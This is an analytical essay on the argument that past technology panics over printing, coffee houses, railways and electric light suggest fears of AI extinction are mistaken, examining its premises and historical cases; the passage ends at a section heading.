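# The argument from failed technology panics, and what survivors can learn from the past

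## The argument and the forms it takes

The argument from failed technology panics holds that today's fears about artificial intelligence (AI), including the fear that it could kill everyone, are probably mistaken because past fears about other inventions were. People once expected disaster from the printing press, the railway and electric light, but the disasters did not come, and few people now would give the inventions up. The argument appears in newspaper columns, think-tank papers, stage debates and social media posts, and specialists disagree about it. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. LeCun often uses the argument, while Bengio thinks the danger of extinction is real.

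### How its defenders put it

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that "every new technology that matters" had set off a moral panic, by which he meant a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. His examples were electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. For evidence he pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, which collects old press clippings of such alarms.

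He added a caveat that shorter versions of the argument leave out. He granted that many new technologies, often ones that also did enormous good, have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is "nothing to be concerned about". But he argued that a panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until serious problems become harder to confront.

Given that caveat, the history alone cannot establish the conclusion, and Andreessen gives other reasons. He argues that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no wants because it did not evolve through a struggle to survive. He adds that those who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis, and that some of them make their living by raising alarm. Readers can assess these reasons without knowing the history of past panics, which adds an explanation of why people would fear AI even if it were harmless.

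That explanation is not evidence that a technology is safe. If every important technology sets off a panic, whether it is dangerous or safe, then a panic carries no information about danger. Someone who learns this should go back to the estimate of danger they held before they heard the alarm, not to a lower one. To conclude that the technology is probably safe, they also need to know that most important technologies turn out safe.

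LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, relies more on the comparison itself. The blogger algon33, in the October 2025 post *The doomers were right*, credits him with likening fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, though without quoting him. His comparison with printing is better documented. In June 2023 he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun reminded the audience that Socrates had objected to writing and the Catholic Church to the printing press. In a post from around the end of 2023, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, he wrote that technologies which spread knowledge "always cause opposition" from people and institutions that want control. He told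 his interviewer at the 2026 VivaTech conference in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, that anyone who blocked language models as too dangerous would be "a medieval obscurantist".

Yann LeCun made his plainest statement of the argument in May 2026. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears wrong and destructive, described AI as just another set of tools, and said there was "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one".

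Writers with less at stake in AI research also made the case that year. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) found "ample guidance" in a list of things that had worried people in their day, from farming, iron and ships to vaccines, television and computers. The list also includes weapons, which don't fit well among inventions that left everyone better off. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented.

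Some defenders claim less. Higgins (2026) writes only about jobs in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that fears that progress will destroy livelihoods are "usually misplaced". A century and a half ago most people worked on farms, and mass unemployment did not follow when machines took over most of that labour. Andreessen makes the same point with two recent scares, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, after which the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. The argument about jobs is easier to test, because economists can measure employment and there are several past cases in which a new machine caused fear and the outcome is known. But a good record on jobs gives little help with the question of whether AI could kill people.

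Others instead collect prophecies of doom, whether or not a technology was the predicted cause. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, and lists famine, overpopulation and peak oil among the earlier predictions that failed. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, begins with the chemical weapons of the First World War, after which leading statesmen expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, then covers the nuclear fears of the Cold War, terrorism and AI. The writer Ben Landau-Taylor has defended a narrower version of the argument that counts past fears of extinction.

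### The premises

Nearly all of these writers leave some steps unspoken. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

(1) Earlier technologies met fears of disaster.

(2) The fears proved wrong.

(3) Those cases are a fair sample of feared technologies.

(4) AI is relevantly like them.

(5) So fears about AI are probably wrong.

The step to (5) is an induction, an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one. A commuter reasons the same way when she expects her bus to be late next Monday because it has been late every Monday this winter. An induction can have true premises and a false conclusion, which is why (5) includes the word "probably".

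Premises (3) and (4) concern the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. A couple who want to know whether their builder will finish their kitchen by Christmas can look at every kitchen fitted in the country or at the last twenty this builder fitted, and the two classes may lead to different estimates. The base rate of an outcome is the share of cases in the class that had that outcome. If the builder finished fifteen of the twenty kitchens late, the base rate of lateness is 75 per cent.

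Two kinds of mistake matter when people count warnings. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not exist or would not have occurred, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A miss is a real harm that nobody warned of, or whose warning people ignored, as when a sofa catches fire and the detector's battery is dead.

The last term is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Someone can lose ten pounds at cards every Friday for years, but someone who stakes the house and loses it has nothing left to win it back with. In the debate over AI, ruin chiefly means human extinction. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that printing helped people with bad intentions to spread falsehoods, but that its benefits were so large that society might accept such risks. He allowed that there is no such trade-off for anyone who believes the risks are existential, though he considers that belief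 "a big jump" and sees no existential risk in current systems. So he and his opponents agree that ruin cannot be weighed against benefits like an ordinary risk, but they disagree about whether it is possible. The history of the printing press, which never threatened anyone with extinction, gives little evidence on that question.

Separating the premises makes it easier to see where each defender's case is weak. Andreessen's "every" is a strong form of (1), and his caveat weakens (2). algon33 disputes (2) directly, arguing that machines did put textile workers out of work and writing did weaken memory, even if the inventions were worth it on balance. A defender who calls such fears wrong therefore has to mean that the benefits outweighed the harm, not that the harm never came.

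Lewis has trouble with both (2) and (3). He counts among his failed prophecies a pundit's warning, made in 2019, of a coming pandemic with a rapid death toll in the tens of millions. A pandemic arrived within months and, by his own figure, killed seven million people in three years. The prediction was too high, but few people would class it with the warning about burnt toast. Lewis also exempts nuclear weapons, which he regards as the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe. So by his own account, the critics of at least one feared technology were right about the danger.

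Mueller's objection to those who warn about AI bears on (2) in a way he may not intend. Some of them put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at 10 per cent. Mueller remarks that if everyone is still here in ten years, they will be free to proclaim that they were 90 per cent right. He is accusing them of evasion, and a forecast that no single outcome can refute does deserve suspicion. But the same reasoning applies to earlier warnings. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent nuclear war. Had he said instead that it was quite likely, the peace that followed would not have proved him wrong. Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial which holds that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If such restraint prevented a disaster, the warning about it may have been sound.

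LeCun's whole argument depends on premise (4). According to the French Tech Journal, he defends it by describing language models as a means of spreading knowledge, like the press, rather than generating it. This is a factual claim about what the models do, and it can become outdated. Anyone who thinks that AI systems now produce knowledge, or act on their own, has no reason to accept the premise.

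### What one old scare could show

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tried on Astral Codex Ten to find an interpretation of the argument that makes it work. He had just come across the coffee version, in which people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and therefore AI will be safe. He parodied it by arguing that somebody once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, and therefore AI is a fish. The two arguments have the same form, but the halibut one convinces nobody because nothing connects halibut to AI. Any force the coffee argument has must therefore come from the unstated premises that connect coffee to AI, (3) and (4).

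Alexander first considers and rejects two general principles that the speaker might have in mind. One is that most technologies don't go wrong. He rejects it because people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The other is that the world has never ended, so doomsday prophecies have a dreadful record. He objects that overpopulation was supposed to kill many people, not everyone, and mass deaths have happened often enough. But he rejects the first principle too quickly. It could be true even if some people choose their examples loosely, and it is the further fact that Andreessen's history lacked. Adding it does change the argument, because if most technologies turn out safe, AI is probably safe whether or not anyone panicked about it, and the old fears are irrelevant.

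Alexander then tries three weaker readings. Coffee might be an existence proof, a single case that refutes a universal claim. One harmless drink that kings feared is enough to answer anyone who thinks alarms are never mistaken, or who is perfectly certain that AI is dangerous, but hardly anyone holds either view. He compares this to a lottery, where one person's win gives another ticket-holder no reason to expect to win.

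Or the speaker might be reminding listeners of other scares that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. A commenter on the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought LeCun may have been priming listeners this way in the Toronto debate, while Mitchell seemed to be using a rule of thumb that talk of extinction is ungrounded because past fears have been exaggerated. Alexander answers that listeners can just as easily recall dangers people worried too little about, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone using the rule first has to show that panics over nothing are more common than failures to worry, a task he places somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

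His reply confuses how often a smoke detector's alarms are false with how often it misses a fire. A family deciding how seriously to take the next alarm should count how many past alarms came with a fire. Fires that didn't set off the detector don't enter that count. Tobacco and leaded petrol are mostly fires of this kind, so they don't change the share of alarms that were false. They do show that the public sometimes worries too little as well as too much, which matters to anyone who wants to discount today's worry on the ground that people worry too much.

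Alarms that were followed by harm count against premise (2). Alexander lists prophecies of mass death that came true, including those of the Second World War and AIDS, though one of his readers on Astral Codex Ten knew someone who would say that nobody predicted those far enough ahead to count. The alarm over coffee may also count against the premise, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that the people who organised in them contributed to both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

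On the third reading, coffee is one piece of evidence among many. Someone who argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine may write a whole article about its good tanks, which prove nothing alone but add a little to a larger case. Alexander says that how much a single example adds depends on how the speaker found it, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that nine in ten alarms are false and that only five in ten are. The listener picks one past alarm at random, and it turns out to be false. That result has a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the odds move from even to nine to five, or about 64 per cent for the first hypothesis. The chance that the next alarm is false rises from 70 to 76 per cent. Now suppose that the example came from an advocate who went looking for a false alarm. The advocate would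 have found one under either hypothesis, so the odds stay even and the listener has learned nothing. Even a random draw helps with AI only if premise (4) holds and the alarm about AI belongs to the same population as the past alarms. And one random case usually adds little to what a person already knows about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed what people mean. One suggested that most threats come to nothing when the people who talk them up stand to gain from being believed, a rule that has nothing to do with technology. The argument's defenders say similar things. Andreessen divides alarmists into "Baptists", who are sincere, and "Bootleggers", who profit, after the two camps that supported Prohibition in the United States. LeCun's advice in Axios was "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have an interest in making their products sound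 powerful. The rule is sensible for judging sales claims, but it changes the reference class from feared technologies to warnings from interested parties. The list of old inventions would then have to be sorted again by who raised each alarm and what they stood to gain.

### The mirror image

Alexander then notes that he has accepted an argument of this kind himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford ruled out nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. (Strictly, in September 1933 Rutherford dismissed only the hope of getting useful power from atoms, since nobody had yet thought of a chain reaction.) The moral is that experts who call superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) impossible may also be wrong. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against overconfidence.

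In numbered form, the two arguments match line by line. The premises of the argument about experts are that (1) experts have declared things impossible, (2) those declarations proved wrong, (3) those cases are a fair sample of such declarations, and (4) superintelligence is relevantly like them. The conclusion is that the experts who rule out superintelligence are probably wrong. The Rutherford story supplies one case for the first two premises and leaves the other two unstated, as the coffee story does. Alexander's own examples show why the third premise is doubtful here too. Experts were wrong to rule out heavier-than-air flying machines but right to rule out perpetual motion, and people rarely retell the cases where experts were right.

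Russell's defenders can argue for a weaker conclusion, that the sceptics *may* be wrong. One case does support that, but the coffee story equally supports the claim that the AI warners may be wrong, and most of them would agree. Alexander concedes that an existence proof can make people only slightly more humble. The possibility that the sceptics are wrong sounds weightier because being wrong about a danger of extinction could mean ruin. Some people then multiply even a 1 per cent chance by the scale of the disaster and become very worried. Sound or not, that reasoning depends on the stakes rather than on the Rutherford case. Alexander notes that at small enough probabilities it would have everyone act on any sufficiently terrible story, and that no one has a good theory of where to stop.

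A newer argument from track records also favours the warners. The historian Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that makes reasonable remarks and has been wrong for over a decade, and one that makes outlandish remarks and has been right. He puts the people who kept calling AI a hoax or a bubble in the first group, and those who fear catastrophe in the second. His reference class is much closer to the question than coffee is, because he judges AI forecasters on their AI forecasts. His argument still needs (3) and (4). Any group chosen because its predictions came true will have an excellent record, so a fair test must also include people who made equally bold predictions and were wrong. The record he cites is also mostly of forecasts that AI would keep getting more capable, and success at those is only indirect evidence for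 the warners' further claim about what very capable systems would do to people.

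## What people feared from printing, railways and electricity, and whether they were wrong

Premise (2) of the argument is that the old fears proved wrong. "Proved wrong" can mean four things, so a historian can't simply look up whether the premise is true. Suppose a neighbour warns a family that their new swimming pool will flood the cellar. The cellar may stay dry, or it may get a little damp. It may flood every spring, and the family may decide that they would rather have the pool than the cellar. Or it may stay dry because they took the warning seriously and dug a drain. Ten years later the family could tell any of these as a funny story about the neighbour, but the warning was a false alarm only if the cellar would have stayed dry without a drain.

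The harm people feared from a technology may never have come, or may have been smaller than they expected. It may have come in full, and people accepted it for the benefits. Or somebody may have acted to reduce it. The difference matters to anyone using the past as a guide to AI, because a harm that never came is a reason to worry less next time, but a harm that people reduced by acting on the warning is a reason to act again.

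### Printing

In 1473 or 1474 Filippo de Strata, a monk who copied manuscripts on the Venetian island of Murano, asked the doge, Venice's head of state, to shut down the city's printing presses. An English translation of his plea appears in History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*. He complained that printers had driven scribes out of work, so that "a true writer dies of hunger". He also thought cheap copies of Ovid and Tibullus, Roman poets who wrote about love and sex, were corrupting the young, and that cheap books let people with no Latin pass themselves off as scholars. Venice had had a press for only about five years, and the doge did nothing.

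Filippo is now famous for calling the printing press a whore. In the translation, he calls writing "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print". The quotation is roughly right, but people tend to repeat it without his point about starving scribes, and without that he looks like a crank rather than a man who thought a machine was taking his living.

His fear for the scribes was premature. The historian Alexander Lee writes in *The war against printing* (Engelsberg Ideas) that Venetian presses had produced 176 editions by the time of the plea and more than 4,000 by 1500. Yet customers went on commissioning manuscripts for decades. Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe, became a printer, then returned to copying by hand when the press collapsed. Printing was also a risky trade, and only ten of the hundred or so printing houses that had worked in Venice up to 1490 survived the century. Copying by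 hand did eventually die out as an ordinary way to make books, and by then few readers wanted it back.

Scholars complained about mistakes in printed books. The Italian humanist Niccolò Perotti wrote in 1470 that the books in circulation were so inaccurate that it would have been better not to print them. Lee thinks such critics had a point. The first edition of Ovid's works, printed in Bologna around 1471, was very bad, but readers treasured it because it was the first and forgot a far better edition that appeared in Rome a few months later.

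The fear with the largest consequences concerned religion. Filippo worried that once ordinary people could read the Bible in crude Italian translations, they would interpret it for themselves and fall into heresy. About forty years later Martin Luther began the Protestant Reformation, and his supporters used the press to spread it. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) estimated that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers may have set up in rich, literate cities that would have turned Protestant anyway, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built the first press, to estimate the effect of printing. Cities near Mainz tended to get presses early. The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected religion only through the press, which is a strong assumption, since other things that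 mattered to religion may also have varied with distance from the middle of Germany.

The wars of religion that followed killed millions. Printing was only one of their causes, and Filippo did not predict them. But he was right that cheap books would weaken the Church's hold on what people believed, and his plea, with its worries about girls reading Ovid, looks mild compared with what happened over the next century and a half.

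Printing also did some harm that he had not thought of. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. People had believed in witches long before the trials, but the theory that witches had formed a conspiracy with the devil was new. In 1487 the friar and inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published it in *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters, with advice on how to interrogate and convict suspects. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) tests whether the book helped the trials to spread. It compares the dates of first trials in 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire with the number of editions of the *Malleus* published in the previous ten years, allowing for battles, weather, trade links and the type of city government. When the number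 of recent editions rose from its average of about one to nearly three, the odds of a first trial rose by about 30 per cent.

This is, as they say, a modest effect on odds that were tiny in any one year. It is also uncertain, because their results are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 3 per cent to more than 70 per cent. A bigger problem for their theory is that cities close to the place of printing were no likelier to start trials than cities further off, although the book should have reached them sooner. They answer that books travel easily and that their catalogue lists editions, not copies sold. Printers may also have been serving an existing demand for persecution, although only five of the nine cities where they produced the book held any trials. The example of neighbouring cities had a larger effect than the book. Religious conflict probably mattered too, since the map in GHDI's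 *Witch Trials and Confessional Conflicts (1300-1850)* (2025) shows the largest concentration of witch hunts where that conflict was most intense. If Rubin is right, printing contributed to the conflict as well, so the two explanations overlap. Nobody can say what share of the 45,000 deaths was due to printing. It may be small, but Filippo's critics can't assume that it is zero.

Printing also had benefits. According to *How the medium shapes the message* (2015), cities that adopted printing early became better at producing scientists and artists. Some of that may be an illusion, because printing also changed who got into the historical record, as the same paper describes. Even so, hardly anyone would now undo the invention, and this is usually what people mean when they say the fear of printing proved wrong. Printing did bring the faulty books, the broken authority of the Church and the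 lost trade that people had feared, but later generations thought the benefits outweighed these harms.

Some well-known stories of hostility to the press are doubtful. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot who wrote a book in praise of scribes in 1492, often appears in lists of its enemies, but Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, calls him one of its most vigorous advocates. He did urge his monks to keep copying, partly because he thought parchment would last a thousand years and paper two hundred at most, as a passage on History of Information shows. He was wrong about paper, since paper copies of the Gutenberg Bible are more than 550 years old. He also had his book on scribes printed. Another popular story is that the Ottoman sultans banned printing. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, whose summary of her research appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman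 Sultans ban print?* (2023), concludes that the surviving sources do not support it. She traces the claim to early modern European scholars trying to explain why the Ottomans did not print.

### Coffee houses

Rulers were the ones who feared coffee houses. Sultan Murad IV closed Istanbul's coffee houses in 1633, a year after mutinous soldiers had killed his grand vizier. On 29 December 1675 Charles II of England ordered every coffee house in the kingdom to close from 10 January, calling them "the great resort of Idle and disaffected persons" who spread scandalous reports about his government. The coffee sellers protested, and two days before the ban was due to begin, Charles let them stay open if they promised to keep seditious papers out.

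Both rulers worried less about the drink than about rooms where strangers could hear the news and argue about it for the price of a cup, and they were right that their opponents met there. algon33 counts this among the fears that came true. In Paris, for example, the journalist Camille Desmoulins climbed on a table outside the Café de Foy on 12 July 1789 and called the crowd to arms, and two days later the Bastille fell.

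Rulers did suffer the harm they feared, but it's unclear how much the coffee houses added to it. The English executed Charles II's father in 1649, three years before London had its first coffee house. If Charles's ban had gone ahead, his critics could have moved to the taverns. It took a Dutch invasion to remove his brother, James II, in 1688.

"Harm" may also be the wrong word. Free political talk was bad for an insecure king but good for most of his subjects. People who now laugh at the fear of coffee houses are mostly glad that the rulers lost, which doesn't mean the rulers had nothing to fear.

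Two comic stories about coffee often accompany this history. One comes from the *Women's Petition Against Coffee*, a London pamphlet of 1674 in which wives complain that the drink has made their husbands impotent. The pamphlet is a bawdy satire, and historians doubt that women wrote it. In the other story, King Gustav III of Sweden tried to prove that coffee was poisonous by making one condemned twin drink it daily while the other drank tea, and both twins outlived him. Historians have questioned whether this experiment took place.

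### Railways

The best-known fear about railways seems to be an invention. In the story, around 1835, when Germany's first steam railway was about to open between Nuremberg and Fürth, a board of Bavarian doctors warned that travel at such speed would drive passengers mad with a disease called *delirium furiosum*, and that even onlookers were at risk. The technology site Gizmodo tells the story as fact. *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“* (Deutinger, 2012), an article on the early railway plans in the archive of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, calls the doctors' opinion a legend that persists in history books.

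Deutinger also describes what Bavarian experts really wrote. In 1815 the engineer Joseph von Baader applied for a patent on an improved horse-drawn iron railway for public use, ten years before the first public passenger line opened in England. Three scholars from the Academy reported on the plan. One thought railways would suit only certain districts, and another found the design clumsy but the idea promising for trade. The third, Julius Konrad von Yelin, condemned it for its mechanical faults and its cost, although nobody had asked him about the cost. By 1826 Baader had built a test track about 250 metres long in the park of Nymphenburg Palace. The Academy's new panel applauded it, but a panel of government officials decided that railways could be profitable only in special cases.

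The officials were badly wrong. Hehl's *Eisenbahnfieber und Länderbahn-Herrlichkeit* says that Germans built about 2,000 kilometres of line in the ten years after 1835, and that the lines made handsome profits. But the officials' mistake was to underrate a new machine, which Russell warns against in his story about Rutherford. Defenders of the argument from failed panics can use the legend of the mad passengers, but the documents are more useful to people who warn about AI.

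People did fear the speed of trains, and some of their fears were sensible. In March 1825 the *Quarterly Review*, a London journal, printed an article that favoured railways but opposed fast trains. Its author thought people would as soon let themselves be fired from a rocket as trust a steam engine going at eighteen or twenty miles an hour, and he hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine. Lists of bad forecasts also attribute to the science writer Dionysius Lardner a prediction that fast trains would suffocate their passengers, but people usually repeat this claim without citing anything he published.

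A limit of nine miles an hour would have removed most of the value of railways, but trains really were dangerous. On the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830, a locomotive ran over the politician William Huskisson, who died that evening. In 1842 a train from Versailles to Paris broke an axle and caught fire. More than fifty people died, many of them because the company had locked the carriage doors.

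Crashes also caused injuries that nobody could see. The novelist Charles Dickens survived a derailment at Staplehurst in Kent in 1865, and according to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, he suffered from anxiety, nightmares and a dread of trains that never fully went away. Other passengers sued the railway companies. British courts could not tell a nervous injury from a fraud, so they turned to doctors, who disagreed. The surgeon John Erichsen argued from 1866 that a jolt could damage the spine without leaving any outward mark. According to Hektoen International, Herbert Page was among the foremost of those who later rejected this view. Page, who was surgeon to a railway company, attributed most of the cases to fright.

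The reassuring evidence about railwaymen has the same weakness. Hörnemann, who writes for the railway museum at Lette in Germany, quotes a doctor's opinion from around 1860 that engine crews mostly enjoyed excellent health and were putting on weight. The doctor worked for the railway, and Hörnemann would find the opinion easier to believe if it came from an independent doctor. Andreessen warns against people who profit from raising an alarm, but people could also profit from denying one.

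Rail travel did not drive healthy passengers mad, but crashes left some survivors with lasting mental injuries, and the railway companies spent decades in court over them. People accepted some of the danger and reduced much of the rest, often only after a disaster. After the Versailles fire, the French stopped locking passengers in. In Britain, government inspectors pressed the companies for years to fit better brakes and signals, but many companies put it off. In June 1889, part of an excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh in Ireland and hit the train behind, killing about eighty people, many of them children. Within three months, Parliament had made automatic brakes and safer signalling compulsory on passenger lines. 1901 was the first year in which no passenger in Britain died in a train accident.

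Some lawyers doubt that such laws do much good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees the same cycle from the printing press and the lift to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. He argues that laws made for one technology soon go out of date and tend to protect the firms already in the market, and that old general principles, such as the duty to pay for harm one has caused, usually serve better. Railway injuries partly support this, since most of the claims rested on ordinary negligence. The old English common law, however, gave the family of someone who died no claim, and Parliament created one only in 1846, with the Campbell Act. That Act is consistent with Dickinson's argument, because it covered every kind of fatal accident and he allows for legal changes that are rare, modest and general. The law of 1889 is harder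 to reconcile with it. That law told one industry what brakes to fit, and Parliament passed it because companies that already faced damages for their crashes had still not fitted them.

### Electric light and power

By the late 1880s a tangle of wires hung over the streets of New York. Some were telegraph lines carrying a harmless current, and others fed street lamps at several thousand volts. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, was working among wires that should have been low-voltage, but one of them had touched a high-voltage line some distance away. The current killed him, and his body hung in the wires for most of an hour above a lunchtime crowd. Others had died in similar accidents, but few in front of so many people.

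Some of the people who raised the alarm about electricity had something to sell. Thomas Edison's companies supplied low-voltage direct current, which could not travel far. They were losing customers to George Westinghouse, who used alternating current. Transformers could raise its voltage for the journey and lower it again before it reached the customer. The engineer Harold Brown had campaigned against alternating current since 1888 and had killed dogs with it in public to show how deadly it was. In the summer of 1889 a newspaper published letters showing that Edison's side had been helping him. That November Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that he would like to prohibit alternating currents, since they were "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". Westinghouse replied that streetcars and gas killed far more New Yorkers than electricity.

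Westinghouse was right about the numbers. Edison was right that a high-voltage wire over a street could kill, but his remedy would have been a disaster, since nearly every home now runs on alternating current. New York found a less drastic remedy. In the winter after Feeks's death, once a court had lifted an injunction protecting the companies, city crews cut down dangerous lines, and the companies moved more of their wires underground. Fire insurers, who paid for fires caused by bad wiring, had been writing wiring rules since the early 1880s. In 1897 they joined with engineers and other trades to produce the National Electrical Code, which American electricians still follow in a much revised form.

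It's hard to say how many lives the rules saved, because electricity use grew enormously over the same decades, equipment improved for other reasons, and we can't compare the twentieth century with one that had no code. But the rules dealt with known causes of death and fire, such as bare or overloaded wires, and those dangers had not gone away by themselves. Almost nobody chooses to live without electricity because of the danger, though it still kills hundreds of Americans a year.

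A familiar story from this period is that President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were afraid to touch the light switches after electricians wired the White House in 1891. Unlike the story of the mad Bavarian passengers, this one comes from a witness. Ike Hoover, one of the electricians, stayed on at the White House for 42 years and told the story in his memoirs. The Harrisons' fear looks less ridiculous given that the newspapers had been full of Feeks's death less than two years before.

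### Hand-picked cases

These histories give some support to algon33's essay in defence of past worriers. The essay offers little evidence for some of its claims, and none for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. algon33 also grants that the worriers got many details wrong, for example by predicting that coffee shops would destroy society rather than stir up rebels.

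The essay's more interesting point is that people who grew up with an invention decide, by their own values, whether its benefits were worth the losses. algon33 suggests that the ancients would find modern lives impoverished because people no longer recite poetry or sing together for entertainment. Filippo would probably say the same about a world in which anyone may read anything. That doesn't make him right, but the claim that "people accepted the harm for the benefits" partly reflects the values of those who were left to judge.

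The blogger titotal objected that hand-picked examples of fears that came true are no better than hand-picked examples of fears that didn't. For the second kind, titotal cited Christians who had predicted the Rapture for the month before, and parents who thought the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism. In titotal's view, sceptics have never denied that new things can do harm, but claim that people tend to overestimate the threat, and only an unbiased collection of cases could test that claim.

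titotal is right about rates, for the same reason that one hand-picked story about coffee proves little, and a fair count would have to include warnings which people heeded in time. But algon33 can damage premise (2) without knowing the rate, because the examples come from the other side. Defenders of the argument chose printing and electric light as clear cases of foolish fear. If the cases they chose turn out to be mixed, then their list does not support the premise, whatever a fuller count might show.

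A sympathetic historian can be too generous to the worriers as well, because five centuries of history contain some later harm to match almost any complaint. It is fairer to judge people by what they said. Filippo said that scribes would starve, and most of them did not. Charles II said that coffee houses bred sedition, which was at least partly true. The writer in the *Quarterly Review* thought that twenty miles an hour was too dangerous, and people eventually made far higher speeds safe.

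The defenders' best point is about remedies. Filippo and Charles wanted an outright ban, as Edison did on alternating current, and in each case a ban would have done far more harm than it prevented. Anyone who wants to ban AI has to explain why that ban would be different. But this argument weighs harms against benefits, so it needs an estimate of the feared harm and doesn't show that the harm was imaginary. Of the fears in these four histories, the ones that look most like pure false alarms, the mad passengers and the poisonous coffee, also have the weakest evidence that anyone in authority held them. That may be because people repeat and embellish good stories but find worries about brakes or bad wiring too dull to pass on.

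In all four cases people feared for specific things, such as their trade, their faith, their throne or their own safety. Human extinction was not among the main fears, and most warnings of it date from after 1918. The harms also came a little at a time, so survivors could count the dead and argue about the cause. One lineman's death helped to get the overhead wires in New York taken down, and the eighty deaths at Armagh led to new brakes on every passenger line in the country. Even where people accepted a harm for the sake of an invention and did nothing to reduce it, they survived to benefit from the invention.

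## How lists of false alarms are chosen, and what fuller counts show

Premise (3) is that the failed fears are a fair sample of feared technologies. But defenders of the argument picked most of the cases themselves, and they were looking for failures. To find out how often warnings about technology are wrong, someone would have to list the warnings without regard to how they turned out, and only then check which were right. Hardly anyone has tried. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest, with 31 American health warnings from the decades after the Second World War. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who study environmental risk, instead collected 88 warnings that other people had already called false alarms and checked whether those people were right.

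### How true warnings leave the list

People call a warning a panic only once they think it was mistaken. So a collection of panics will consist of mistakes, however many of the original warnings came true. It can't show how often warnings are wrong, just as a hospital can't learn how often its doctors misdiagnose patients by reading only the complaints.

Warnings that came true are now known as something else. The warning about cigarettes is a famous discovery in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. The warning about leaded petrol became a regulation, and most people come across the one about asbestos when they have to pay for a survey before renovating an old house. Someone collecting foolish fears has no reason to look among scientific discoveries, regulations or building surveys.

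Yet for a long time many people thought they could ignore all three warnings. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, counts more than forty years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before governments acted on the science to protect the public. That slightly overstates the delay, since American cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966, but smoking still kills more than seven million people a year.

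Leaded petrol took longer. In 1924 workers making the lead additive in New Jersey died after hallucinating and convulsing, and the next year senior public health scientists warned against putting it in petrol. The US government held a one-day hearing, and sales soon resumed. According to Gee, the industry then controlled almost all research into leaded petrol until the 1970s, and argued that "normal" levels of lead in people's blood were natural and therefore safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson told the US Congress in 1966 that public health agencies were violating their duties by working with the industry to decide whether there was a danger. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

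The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999. Gee lists asbestos, tobacco and lead among the products whose makers defended them by exaggerating scientific uncertainty.

People ignored warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol, which Scott Alexander cited on Astral Codex Ten. Both therefore belong in any count of alarms, as true alarms rather than missed dangers.

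Because of this delay, a recent fear may be listed as a false alarm only because the evidence of harm has not yet arrived. A writer in 1935 could have listed leaded petrol, since cars had run on it for ten years and city dwellers were not suddenly dying, but slow poisons look harmless for a long time.

### Thirty-one warnings, judged a generation later

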